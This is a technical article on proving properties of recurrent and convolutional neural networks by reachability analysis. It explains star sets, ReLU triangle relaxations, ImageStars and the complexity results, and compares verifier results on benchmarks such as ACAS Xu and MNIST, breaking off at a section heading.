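# Verifying recurrent and convolutional neural networks by reachability: star sets, ImageStars and analysis over time steps

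## What a verifier must prove about a recurrent or convolutional network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, too many to test one at a time. Most work in the field concerns feedforward networks, including the convolutional networks that classify images. These process each input independently of earlier ones. Less work concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence such as speech step by step and keep a memory of what came before.

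Speaker recognition gives a concrete case. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, studied recurrent networks that read 40 numbers at each time step and assign a score to each of 20 possible speakers. The highest score decides the answer. Suppose that noise may move every one of the 40 numbers, at every step, up or down by at most 0.01. Can any combination of such changes alter the speaker that the network outputs? Over 20 steps, 800 numbers can move independently, and a proof has to rule out every combination of movements at once. (The test inputs in this study were 25 random vectors that stay constant over time, so they only stand in for recordings.)

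### The problem and its answers

Let $f$ be the network, regarded as a function from input vectors to output vectors. The input set $X$ contains all the inputs for which the property must hold, and the unsafe set $U$ contains all the outputs that would violate it. The reachable set $f(X)$ consists of every output that the network can produce from $X$. The network has the property exactly when

$$f(X)\cap U=\emptyset .$$

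In the speaker example $X$ is a box with 800 sides, each an interval of width 0.02 around the original value. If the original answer is speaker $c$, then $U$ contains every output in which some other speaker scores at least as high as $c$. That makes 19 linear inequalities, any one of which is enough for a violation. This property is local robustness. For an original input $x_0$ and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to each input value, the input set is

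$$X=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},$$

where the norm is the largest change in any single coordinate.

A proof of local robustness for one recording does not cover the next, so Tran and colleagues measure a network by the share of test sequences with a proof. If 20 of 25 sequences have one, the average robustness is 0.8. Robustness also does not mean that the original answer was right. But it can be stated formally, whereas Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could state formally when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network.

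A network small enough to check by hand shows how the answers arise. It comes from Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, and computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a very common activation function, the nonlinear step that follows the weighted sums in a layer. Not every input of at most 5 gives an output below 20, because the input −10 gives exactly 20. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once.

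Now let $X$ be the interval from −5 to 5. The reachable set is the interval from 0 to 10. A quick way to bound it is to bound each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 5 and the second between 0 and 10, so the sum lies between 0 and 15. This interval is an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. It is too wide here because no input makes both terms positive. If unsafe outputs start at 16, the over-approximation contains none of them and the property holds. If they start at 12, it overlaps $U$ even though the network is safe. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such an apparent violation a false alarm. A verifier that cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real violation has to return "unknown" or compute a tighter set.

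So a verifier can give three answers: proved, counterexample and unknown. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes them as 1, −1 and 0. Many tools print "unsat", short for "unsatisfiable", for a proved property because they search for a violation and find that none exists.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no, never "unknown". The interval calculation above is sound but incomplete. Tran and colleagues' exact method is sound and complete, while their faster over-approximating method is only sound. The exact method represents reachable sets by star sets, each of which is a centre plus weighted generators, with linear constraints on the weights. These guarantees apply to the network as a function on real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness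 in the Real World* that they need not hold when the same network runs in floating-point arithmetic on actual hardware.

The field gives priority to soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring rules that award 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong result, so one error cancels fifteen correct results. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it.

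### Why testing and attacks cannot prove robustness

An adversarial attack searches the input set for a counterexample, often by following the gradient of the network's scores. One counterexample is enough to refute robustness. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a speech example in which a small perturbation of the spoken word "stop" can lead a network to output "go". A failed attack does not prove robustness, because it may have missed a counterexample. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write that attacks and testing "cannot guarantee the absence of errors".

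Testing more samples still does not prove that a property holds for every input. The box of the speaker example has $2^{800}$ corners, about $7\times10^{240}$, which is too many to test. Even testing every corner would not be a proof, because the worst input may lie in the interior. On the interval from −5 to 5, for example, the small network above outputs 10 and 5 at the two ends but 0 at the midpoint. Testing only the ends would miss that it violates the property "the output stays above 1".

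A tool could search for a counterexample for a while and report "proved" if it finds none. As Szász and colleagues point out, such a tool is complete, since it reports every true property as true, but it is unsound. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, is roughly of this type. It samples the input box, refines the extreme outputs by local optimisation and labels its "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound.

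For one competition benchmark on small image transformers, the organisers discarded images on which a gradient attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and images that a basic bounding method verified easily. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network. Attacks still save a verifier work. NNV, the tool in which Tran and colleagues implemented their method, first checks a fixed number of samples for a counterexample and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

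### What a convolutional network computes

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function. The first two steps form an affine map, which sends a set with flat sides exactly to another set with flat sides. The ReLU activation function is harder to handle. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0. If the input stays on one side of zero throughout the input set $X$, the neuron is stable and a verifier can treat it as linear. A neuron is unstable if its input can be negative or positive over $X$.

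For inputs from 1 to 5, both neurons of the small network are stable and $f(x)=x$. For inputs from −5 to 5, both are unstable, and an exact analysis must treat two cases separately, with $f(x)=x$ for positive inputs and $f(x)=-2x$ for negative ones. With $n$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^n$ cases, though many may be impossible. In this network, two of the four combinations are impossible except at $x=0$.

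A convolution is a layer whose weights repeat. A small array of weights, the filter, slides over the image, and at each position the layer computes the same weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. For filter $k$, with one weight $K_{k,c}(p,q)$ for each colour channel $c$ and each offset $(p,q)$ within the filter, the output at position $(i,j)$ is

$$y_k(i,j)=b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{p,q}K_{k,c}(p,q)\,x_c(i+p,\,j+q).$$

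In one dimension, the filter $(1,-1)$ turns the row $(3,5,4)$ into $(3-5,\;5-4)=(-2,1)$. Applying the matrix with rows $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$ gives the same result. Bollig therefore treats a convolutional layer as an ordinary layer with weight 0 wherever a connection is missing, so any method for ordinary layers applies in principle to convolutions.

Pooling layers then shrink the image. Average pooling replaces each small window with its mean, which is also linear. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, which is piecewise linear, like ReLU. Since $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$, a verifier that can handle ReLU can also handle a maximum.

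These networks are hard to verify because of their size. A colour image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, usually enters a network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 input values. A layer of 64 filters, each 3 × 3 over the three channels, has only 1,792 weights and biases. If the layer keeps the width and height of the image, it outputs about 3.2 million values, each of which may feed an unstable ReLU. The equivalent matrix has about 480 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

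The difficulty of verification depends as much on the size of the input set as on the size of the network. The competition includes a benchmark on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Verifying a single-pixel change is far easier because a pixel has only three values, so the verifier follows three directions of change through the network instead of 150,528.

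### What a recurrent network computes

Recurrent networks in verification studies are usually much smaller. Their difficulty comes from repetition. At step $t$ a plain recurrent layer combines the current input $x_t$ with its hidden state from the step before, the vector $h_{t-1}$ that serves as its memory:

$$h_t=f\!\left(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1}+W_{hx}\,x_t+b\right),\qquad o_t=f_o\!\left(W_{oh}\,h_t+b_o\right).$$

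Here $f$ and $f_o$ are activation functions, $o_t$ is the output, and $h_0$ is normally zero. The network uses the same matrices at every step. Long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent unit (GRU) cells add gates to this update to control how much of the old state the cell keeps and how much of the new input enters. The gates use smooth activation functions and multiply two uncertain quantities, so the case analysis for ReLU does not apply to them.

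Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the plain update with a single neuron, $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}+x_t)$. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the states 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If each input can instead be any value between −3 and 3, the state lies between 0 and 3 after one step, between 0 and 6 after two, and between 0 and 15 after five. The verifier can therefore prove that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

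In this example the range grows by 3 at each step because the weight on the old state is 1. With a weight of 2, the upper limits would be 3, 9, 21, 45 and 93. Over-approximation error would also double at each step, so an overestimate of 0.1 in the first state would grow to 1.6 by the fifth. A small overestimate at the first step can therefore make the computed range overlap the unsafe set after twenty steps, and the verifier must then return "unknown" for a network that may be safe.

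Exact analysis avoids this error but may have to consider far more cases. A neuron may be active at one step and inactive at the next, so four recurrent ReLU neurons over 20 steps have 80 separate on-or-off states, which allow up to $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, combinations. The obvious way to reuse existing tools is to unroll the network, which means rewriting it as one feedforward network with a copy of the layer for each step. The size of the unrolled network grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, which Jacoby and colleagues note can reach hundreds of steps in real applications. Both approaches assume a fixed number of steps. For sequences of unlimited length, the general verification problem is undecidable.

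### NP-completeness and what it implies

The explosion of cases reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in $X$ has its output in $U$ is NP-complete when $X$ and $U$ are described by linear inequalities. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of them. No known algorithm solves them all in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists. A counterexample is a solution, so it can be checked quickly, but a proof of safety must show that no counterexample exists, and no known type of certificate for this is always short.

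Katz, Barrett and colleagues first stated the result in *Reluplex* (2017). Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The original proof that the problem is in NP relied on guessing a violating input, but did not show that such an input can have a limited number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. The network is then linear, and solving a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints) determines in polynomial time whether a violating input exists for that guess.

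For hardness, the proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". In the version that Bollig presents, each variable becomes an input $r$, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a clause over three variables becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-r_1-r_2-r_3),$$

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as $1-r$. The sum over $k$ clauses equals $k$ only if every clause holds. Since inputs are real numbers, something must also exclude values such as one half. The extra output $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-r)-0.5$ does so, because it is zero only at $r=0$ and $r=1$. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would thus be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

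The worst-case difficulty of the reachability problem depends on how many ReLU neurons can switch between active and inactive, and has little to do with depth. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, but becomes solvable in polynomial time once the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

But this result is about worst cases. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Splitting every ReLU into its two cases would have given $2^{300}$ subproblems, but their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. The hard networks in the hardness proof are artificial, and their difficulty might depend on finely tuned weights, in which case a little noise would remove it.

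Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that this hope fails in general. The construction encodes a puzzle with $m$ clauses in a network whose largest output falls by one third for each clause that must remain unsatisfied. The largest outputs for satisfiable and badly unsatisfiable puzzles then lie on opposite sides of a threshold, each at least $m/60$ away from it. Adding random noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. Therefore, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of every network.

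Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and neither theorem can be used to predict how long a verifier will need for a particular photograph or recording. That time depends on the network, the radius and how many neurons the input set leaves unstable, and only experiments can measure it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), a study of training methods meant to make networks provably robust, reports that verifying challenging properties often remains infeasible within reasonable computing budgets.

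## Star sets and how they pass through a layer

To avoid false alarms like the one on the small network, a verifier uses a fuller description of the set at each layer than a separate interval for each neuron. The verifier has to multiply the set by a weight matrix, cut it where a ReLU switches, and find the smallest and largest value of every neuron.

One option is to describe the set by one linear inequality for each flat face. Cutting the set then only adds an inequality, but multiplying it by a matrix is hard because the usual method converts the faces into corners and back, which is infeasible for the 800-dimensional box of the speaker example. A star set avoids this conversion by keeping its inequalities in the input coordinates, so the multiplication changes only the map from those coordinates to the current layer.

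### Centre, generators and constraints

A star set has the form

$$\Theta=\{\,c+\alpha_1v_1+\dots+\alpha_mv_m \;:\; C\alpha\le d\,\}.$$

The centre $c$ and the generators $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are vectors with one entry per neuron, and the matrix $V$ has the generators as its columns. The weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ are the predicate variables. Each of the $p$ rows of $C\alpha\le d$ is one linear constraint on them.

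For a single time step of the speaker example, the centre is the 40 original numbers. Each of the 40 generators changes only one number, and the constraints are 80 inequalities that keep every $\alpha_i$ between −0.01 and 0.01. Any other bounded set with flat faces, $\{x: Cx\le d\}$, can also be written as a star, with zero as the centre, the columns of the identity matrix as the generators, and the same inequalities as the constraints.

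Stars came from the analysis of large linear systems. In 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied them to feedforward ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) still use the definition in *NNV3*, which describes the current version of the NNV tool, as a common template in which the centre and generators can also be images or videos.

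### Affine maps, half-spaces and sums

Applying the weights $W$ and biases $b$ of a layer to a point of the star gives

$$W(c+V\alpha)+b=(Wc+b)+(WV)\alpha .$$

The affine map $x \mapsto Wx+b$ turns a star with centre $c$ and generators $V$ into a star with centre $Wc+b$ and generators $WV$. The constraints and the number of variables stay the same, even if the next layer has many more neurons. The step is exact and takes one matrix multiplication.

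A half-space consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary, $h^{\mathsf T}x\le g$. Substituting $x=c+V\alpha$ turns this condition into

$$(h^{\mathsf T}V)\,\alpha\le g-h^{\mathsf T}c ,$$

which is one more row for $C$ and $d$. The centre and generators stay as they were. The final safety check uses the same operation. The verifier intersects the output star with the unsafe set and gives the combined constraints to a linear programming solver. If no $\alpha$ satisfies them all, the star does not meet the unsafe set.

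The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For two stars,

$$\Theta_1\oplus\Theta_2=\{(c_1+c_2)+V_1\alpha+V_2\beta \;:\; C_1\alpha\le d_1,\; C_2\beta\le d_2\}.$$

The Minkowski sum of two stars has the variables and constraints of both. A recurrent layer needs this operation because every time step brings new inputs that vary independently of the old ones. If the two stars depend on the same inputs, the sum is still sound but too large. For example, let $y_1=\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ and $y_2=\alpha_1-\alpha_2$, with both variables between −1 and 1. Each of $y_1$ and $y_2$ ranges from −2 to 2, so the Minkowski sum of their ranges runs from −4 to 4. But $y_1+y_2=2\alpha_1$ stays between −2 and 2. Applying an affine map to a single star that contains both values gives this smaller range.

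### The exact ReLU step

ReLU acts on one neuron at a time, so the algorithm of Tran and colleagues treats a layer of $n$ neurons as a sequence of $n$ steps. For neuron $i$, it first finds the range $[l,u]$ of the input $x_i$ over the star. If $l\ge0$, the star passes through unchanged. If $u\le0$, the algorithm sets entry $i$ of the centre and of every generator to zero. If $l<0<u$, the neuron is unstable, and the algorithm splits the star in two at $x_i=0$. The half with $x_i\ge0$ passes through unchanged, and the algorithm sets entry $i$ to zero in the other half.

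The pair $y_1,y_2$ from above makes a small complete example once it feeds a third value,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2).$$

The input star has centre zero, two unit generators and the four constraints $-1\le\alpha_1,\alpha_2\le1$. After the affine map the generators are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both neurons are unstable, so the first cut gives two stars and the second gives four, one for each combination of signs:

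$$z=\begin{cases}2\alpha_1 & \text{if } \alpha_1\ge|\alpha_2| \quad(\text{both active})\\ \alpha_1+\alpha_2 & \text{if } \alpha_2\ge|\alpha_1| \quad(\text{only } y_1 \text{ active})\\ \alpha_1-\alpha_2 & \text{if } -\alpha_2\ge|\alpha_1| \quad(\text{only } y_2 \text{ active})\\ 0 & \text{if } -\alpha_1\ge|\alpha_2| \quad(\text{both inactive}).\end{cases}$$

In each of the first three cases $z$ runs from 0 to 2. The exact range of $z$ is therefore [0, 2].

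The exact step never introduces new variables, so $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ still refer to the original input at the end of the network, which makes it possible to recover every violation. Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. In the first star, $2\alpha_1\ge1.5$ means $\alpha_1\ge0.75$. Together with $\alpha_1\ge|\alpha_2|$, this defines a region of the input square where every point is a counterexample. The second and third stars give one region each, and the three regions together contain all the counterexamples. A gradient attack finds individual counterexamples but does not show whether others remain.

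The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of stars, which each unstable neuron can double. Many of the cuts never happen because an earlier cut often fixes the sign of a later neuron.

### The triangle relaxation

To keep a single star, the verifier has to replace the bent graph of ReLU by a convex region that contains it. Over a range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the smallest such region is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The algorithm introduces a new predicate variable $\alpha_{m+1}$ for the output of the neuron and adds the three sides of the triangle as constraints:

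$$\alpha_{m+1}\ge0,\qquad \alpha_{m+1}\ge x_i,\qquad \alpha_{m+1}\le\frac{u\,(x_i-l)}{u-l}.$$

The third side is the straight line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. Since $x_i=c_i+V_i\alpha$, where $V_i$ is row $i$ of the generator matrix, all three are linear in the predicate variables. The third becomes

$$\alpha_{m+1}-\frac{u}{u-l}V_i\,\alpha\le\frac{u\,(c_i-l)}{u-l}.$$

Finally, the algorithm sets entry $i$ of the centre and of the old generators to zero and adds a new generator with a 1 in position $i$, so that the neuron's value is now $\alpha_{m+1}$. (The pseudocode of Tran and colleagues prints the last right-hand side as $\frac{ul}{u-l}(1-c_i)$, which does not follow from the inequality. In the example here it would leave an empty star, and a verifier that trusts an empty star would prove any property at all.)

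Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) point out in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* that no convex relaxation with linear constraints can be tighter than the triangle relaxation. This holds for a single neuron, but relaxing two neurons separately can still allow combinations of outputs that the network cannot produce.

The example shows how. Both neurons range from −2 to 2, so the upper sides of the triangles are $\alpha_3\le1+y_1/2$ and $\alpha_4\le1+y_2/2$. Adding them gives

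$$z=\alpha_3+\alpha_4\le 2+\tfrac12(y_1+y_2)=2+\alpha_1\le3 .$$

The upper bound of 3 occurs at $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$, where both neurons actually output 1 but each triangle allows values up to 1.5. The smallest value is 0, so the triangle star gives the range [0, 3].

The following table compares the growth of a star with $m$ variables and $p$ constraints under each operation.

| Operation | Stars afterwards | Variables | Constraints in each star |
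|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | 1 | $m$ | $p$ |
| Intersection with one half-space | 1 | $m$ | $p+1$ |
| Minkowski sum with a star of $m'$ variables and $p'$ constraints | 1 | $m+m'$ | $p+p'$ |
| Exact ReLU on one unstable neuron | 2 | $m$ | $p+1$ |
| Triangle relaxation of one unstable neuron | 1 | $m+1$ | $p+3$ |

With the triangle, a network of $N$ neurons ends with one star of at most $m+N$ variables and $p+3N$ constraints. Growth is linear instead of exponential, but every later linear program must include all of these constraints.

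### What zonotopes and intervals lose

A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are separate limits on each variable, usually from −1 to 1. It is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a triangle. Zonotope methods enclose the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram instead. In the example the parallelogram gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)\;\to\;\tfrac12y_1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12\beta_1,\qquad -1\le\beta_1\le1,$$

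and the same for $y_2$ with a second new variable $\beta_2$. The sum is $z=1+\alpha_1+\tfrac12(\beta_1+\beta_2)$, which ranges over [−1, 3]. Plain intervals bound each ReLU between 0 and 2 and give [0, 4].

| Representation | Range of $z$ | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stars (four) | [0, 2] | none |
| Triangle star | [0, 3] | the exact output for a given input |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | also the two lower sides of the triangle |
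| Intervals | [0, 4] | the shared dependence of $y_1$ and $y_2$ on the inputs |

The interval bound of 4 would need $y_1=y_2=2$. This is impossible because $y_1=2$ requires $\alpha_2=1$ and $y_2=2$ requires $\alpha_2=-1$, but intervals don't track the dependence on $\alpha_2$. The zonotope does, so its upper bound is as good as the triangle's. Its lower bound is worse than the interval one because the parallelogram includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

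The choice matters only when the edge of the unsafe set lies between two methods' bounds. If outputs from 3.5 upward are unsafe, both the triangle star and the zonotope prove safety. If outputs from 2.5 upward are unsafe, only the exact stars do. If outputs below −0.5 are unsafe, the intervals prove safety and the zonotope fails. In deeper networks the errors compound, because a range that is too wide at one layer makes the triangles at the next layer larger.

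### Two ways to find a neuron's range

Every ReLU step needs $l$ and $u$. The exact way is to minimise and maximise $x_i$ over the star, which takes two linear programs (LPs) per neuron. The fast way looks only at the individual limits $l_j\le\alpha_j\le u_j$ of the predicate variables and ignores every constraint that links them:

$$x_i^{\min}=c_i+\sum_j\min(V_{ij}l_j,\,V_{ij}u_j),\qquad x_i^{\max}=c_i+\sum_j\max(V_{ij}l_j,\,V_{ij}u_j).$$

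The estimate and the LP give the same bounds on the first layer because the input set is a box, but they can differ on later layers. In the triangle star, $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ each lie between 0 and 2, so the estimate for $z$ is [0, 4], which is no tighter than interval arithmetic gives. Solving an LP gives [0, 3].

Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-3.5)$. The LP range of the input is [−3.5, −0.5], so the neuron is inactive and outputs exactly 0. The estimated range is [−3.5, 0.5], so an algorithm that relies on it treats the neuron as unstable and adds a triangle whose upper side is $z/8$. This raises the output's upper bound from 0 to 0.375. The result is still sound, but the star is looser, and no later step removes the slack.

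In exact analysis an estimate does no such harm, because the verifier only has to determine whether the range crosses zero. If the estimate does not cross zero, neither does the true range, and the verifier can skip the LPs; otherwise it solves them. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) implements this check as a zonotope pre-filter. Its tool, nnenum, keeps a zonotope beside each star. Both undergo the same matrix multiplications and the same zeroing of entries, so they can share one centre and one set of generators. Cuts add constraints only to the star, so the zonotope always contains it.

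The tool uses two refinements. The first is to store one sample point from each star. If $x_i$ is positive at that point, its maximum over the star must also be positive, so one LP for the minimum is enough to determine whether the neuron is unstable. The second is to shrink the zonotope after a cut. For example, if $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ both lie between −1 and 1, the new constraint $\alpha_1+\alpha_2\ge1$ means that both must be at least 0. The zonotope cannot store the slanted constraint itself, but raising both lower limits to 0 makes its later estimates tighter.

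Bak and colleagues tested each change on 180 problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The problems came from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had partly verified in 2017. Following one branch to the end before starting the next, instead of advancing all branches layer by layer, raised the number solved from about 90 to about 120. Most of that gain came from unsafe problems, where the search can find a violation early by going deep into one branch. Faster range checks, including the pre-filter and sample points, raised the number to about 145. With the remaining improvements and 12 parallel threads, a laptop solved all 180.

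### The relaxation factor

Over-approximate analysis has no later exact check, so the verifier must choose in advance which ranges to compute with an LP. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* introduced the relaxation factor in 2021 to control this choice. At 0% the verifier solves the LPs for all unstable neurons, at 50% it solves them for half, and at 100% it uses estimates for all of them.

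The verifier solves LPs for the neurons whose loose ranges would add the most error. In their 2023 work on recurrent networks, Tran and colleagues first estimate all ranges, then rank the unstable neurons by the size of their triangles and optimise the ranges of the largest. Their pseudocode ranks by $u(u-l)$, although the area of the triangle is $-lu/2$, and the two measures can give different rankings. For example, a range from −1 to 3 scores 12 and a range from −3 to 2 scores 10, but the first range's triangle has half the area of the second's.

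*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, states that the relaxed star contains the ordinary triangle star, which contains the exact reachable set. More relaxation can therefore change a result from "proved" to "unknown", but it cannot produce a false proof.

### The 2019 experiments and later tests

The study that introduced star reachability for neural networks used two kinds of network, one of which was ACAS Xu. The 45 ACAS Xu networks replace a lookup table of about 2 GB. Each has five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs that score possible advisories. Tran and colleagues chose 17 combinations of network and property, and the network satisfies the property in all of them. In 16, an intruder is directly ahead and the network must not advise "clear of conflict".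 In the other, the score for that advisory must not exceed 1,500.

They compared stars with Reluplex, a tool by Katz and colleagues, and with an exact method that lists the faces of each set. They also reimplemented two over-approximate methods, zonotopes and DeepPoly, inside NNV. DeepPoly is a linear bound propagation method whose "abstract domain" keeps only one lower side of the triangle.

| Method | Proved, of 17 | Average speed relative to Reluplex |
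|---|---|---|
| Exact stars, 90 cores | 17 | 19 times faster |
| Triangle star, 1 core | 14 | 118 times faster |
| Abstract domain | 6 | 150 times faster |
| Zonotope | 5 | about 12,700 times faster |

Much of the exact method's 19-fold advantage over Reluplex comes from using multiple cores, which Reluplex did not do. On the one problem where the study reports how the number of cores affects running time, the exact star method took 790 seconds on a single core, while Reluplex took 653. Ten cores cut the star method's time to 80 seconds. The work divides well because each star can be processed through the rest of the network independently. The comparison with the face-listing method is better evidence about the representation, since both methods ran on 90 cores. The face-listing method exceeded its one-hour limit on 7 of the 17 problems and was more than 35 times slower than the star method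 on each of the other ten.

Precision explains the difference between 14 proofs and 5. The zonotope method needed about a tenth of a second or less per problem because it finds ranges by adding up generators. The triangle star took between 5.5 and 14 seconds, mostly spent solving LPs. A loose bound is still enough when the unsafe set is far away. All three over-approximate methods proved the limit of 1,500. The zonotope took 0.07 seconds, while exact stars took nearly 25 minutes. Bak and colleagues later noted that the score being limited never exceeds 1 on that network.

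To test counterexample recovery, Tran and colleagues changed a property so that one network violated it. The exact reachable set consisted of 421 stars, far below the worst case of $2^{300}$, and 60 of them reached the unsafe region. Converting these 60 back into the complete set of violating inputs took just under a second.

The other experiment measured the largest perturbation radius at which each method could prove robustness. It used a single image of the digit 1 and five networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. All 784 pixels could change.

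| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | Abstract domain | Triangle star | Exact stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timeout |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timeout |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timeout |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timeout |

The gains over the abstract domain are about 4 to 6% on the deeper networks, and there is no gain with one hidden layer. One image is weak evidence for any general ranking. The exact column is more informative about scale. With 140 neurons and 784 free inputs, the exact analysis ran out of memory beyond a radius of 0.0058, although it had handled 300 neurons with five inputs.

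The triangle star also looked better on the 17 aircraft problems than it did in larger tests. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested two of the standard properties on all 45 networks. Each property holds on 42 of them. The triangle star proved 29 of these cases for the first property and 32 for the second, while the zonotope proved 2 and 1. Exact stars decided every case, as did ReluVal, a tool that repeatedly splits the input box and applies interval bounds. For the second property, ReluVal needed 27 seconds and exact stars needed 470. On the 180 problems of Bak and colleagues, which cover four properties, the triangle star proved only 68. Exact enumeration was also quick on those 68, so the relaxation gained little on these networks.

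NNV's current methods show the same trade-off. Tumlin and colleagues reran them on 20 ACAS Xu problems for each of the two properties, with a limit of 900 seconds. These are the results for the first property:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timeout | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 |
| Triangle star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Triangle star, 50% relaxation | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |

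The complete method proved fewer properties than the incomplete one because it ran out of time. Relaxing half of the ranges saved 0.4 seconds per problem but lost nine of the ten proofs. On a different benchmark, with 50 problems on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the same relaxation nearly halved the time and lost none of the 32 proofs. No single setting suits every network, so in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NNV chose between exact and over-approximate stars for each benchmark based on the size of the network and its input.

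## ImageStars: sets of images in a convolutional network

The star sets defined so far contain vectors. To use them on an image classifier, a verifier would have to flatten every image into a long vector and turn every convolution into a huge matrix of mostly zeros. Tran, Bak and colleagues avoided the matrix in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) by keeping the centre and the generators as images.

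### Definition and a small example

An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and generators are images with the same height $h$, width $w$ and number of channels $n_c$:

$$\Theta=\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha\le d\,\Big\},\qquad c,v_1,\dots,v_m\in\mathbb{R}^{h\times w\times n_c}.$$

The predicate variables and their linear constraints are the same as in an ordinary star. The tool stores the centre and the generators together in a four-dimensional array whose last dimension indexes the images.

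For local robustness, the centre is the original photograph, and each pixel value that may change has its own generator, with a 1 at that position and zeros elsewhere. VeriVITAL's *Set Representations*, a guide by the Vanderbilt University group that develops NNV, describes a constructor that builds this set from an image and lower and upper limits for each pixel. A generator can also be a whole pattern, such as the difference between a photograph and an attacked version of it, so that one variable changes all the affected pixels together.

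Tran and colleagues explain their method on a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, in which the second pixel of the first row may move up or down by at most 2. The set needs one generator and one variable, with $-2\le\alpha\le2$. The 2 × 2 window in the top left corner contains the values $4+\alpha$, 3, 2 and 0. With the 0 above the 2 in the left column, the window is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 4+\alpha\\ 2 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

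### Layers that keep the set exact

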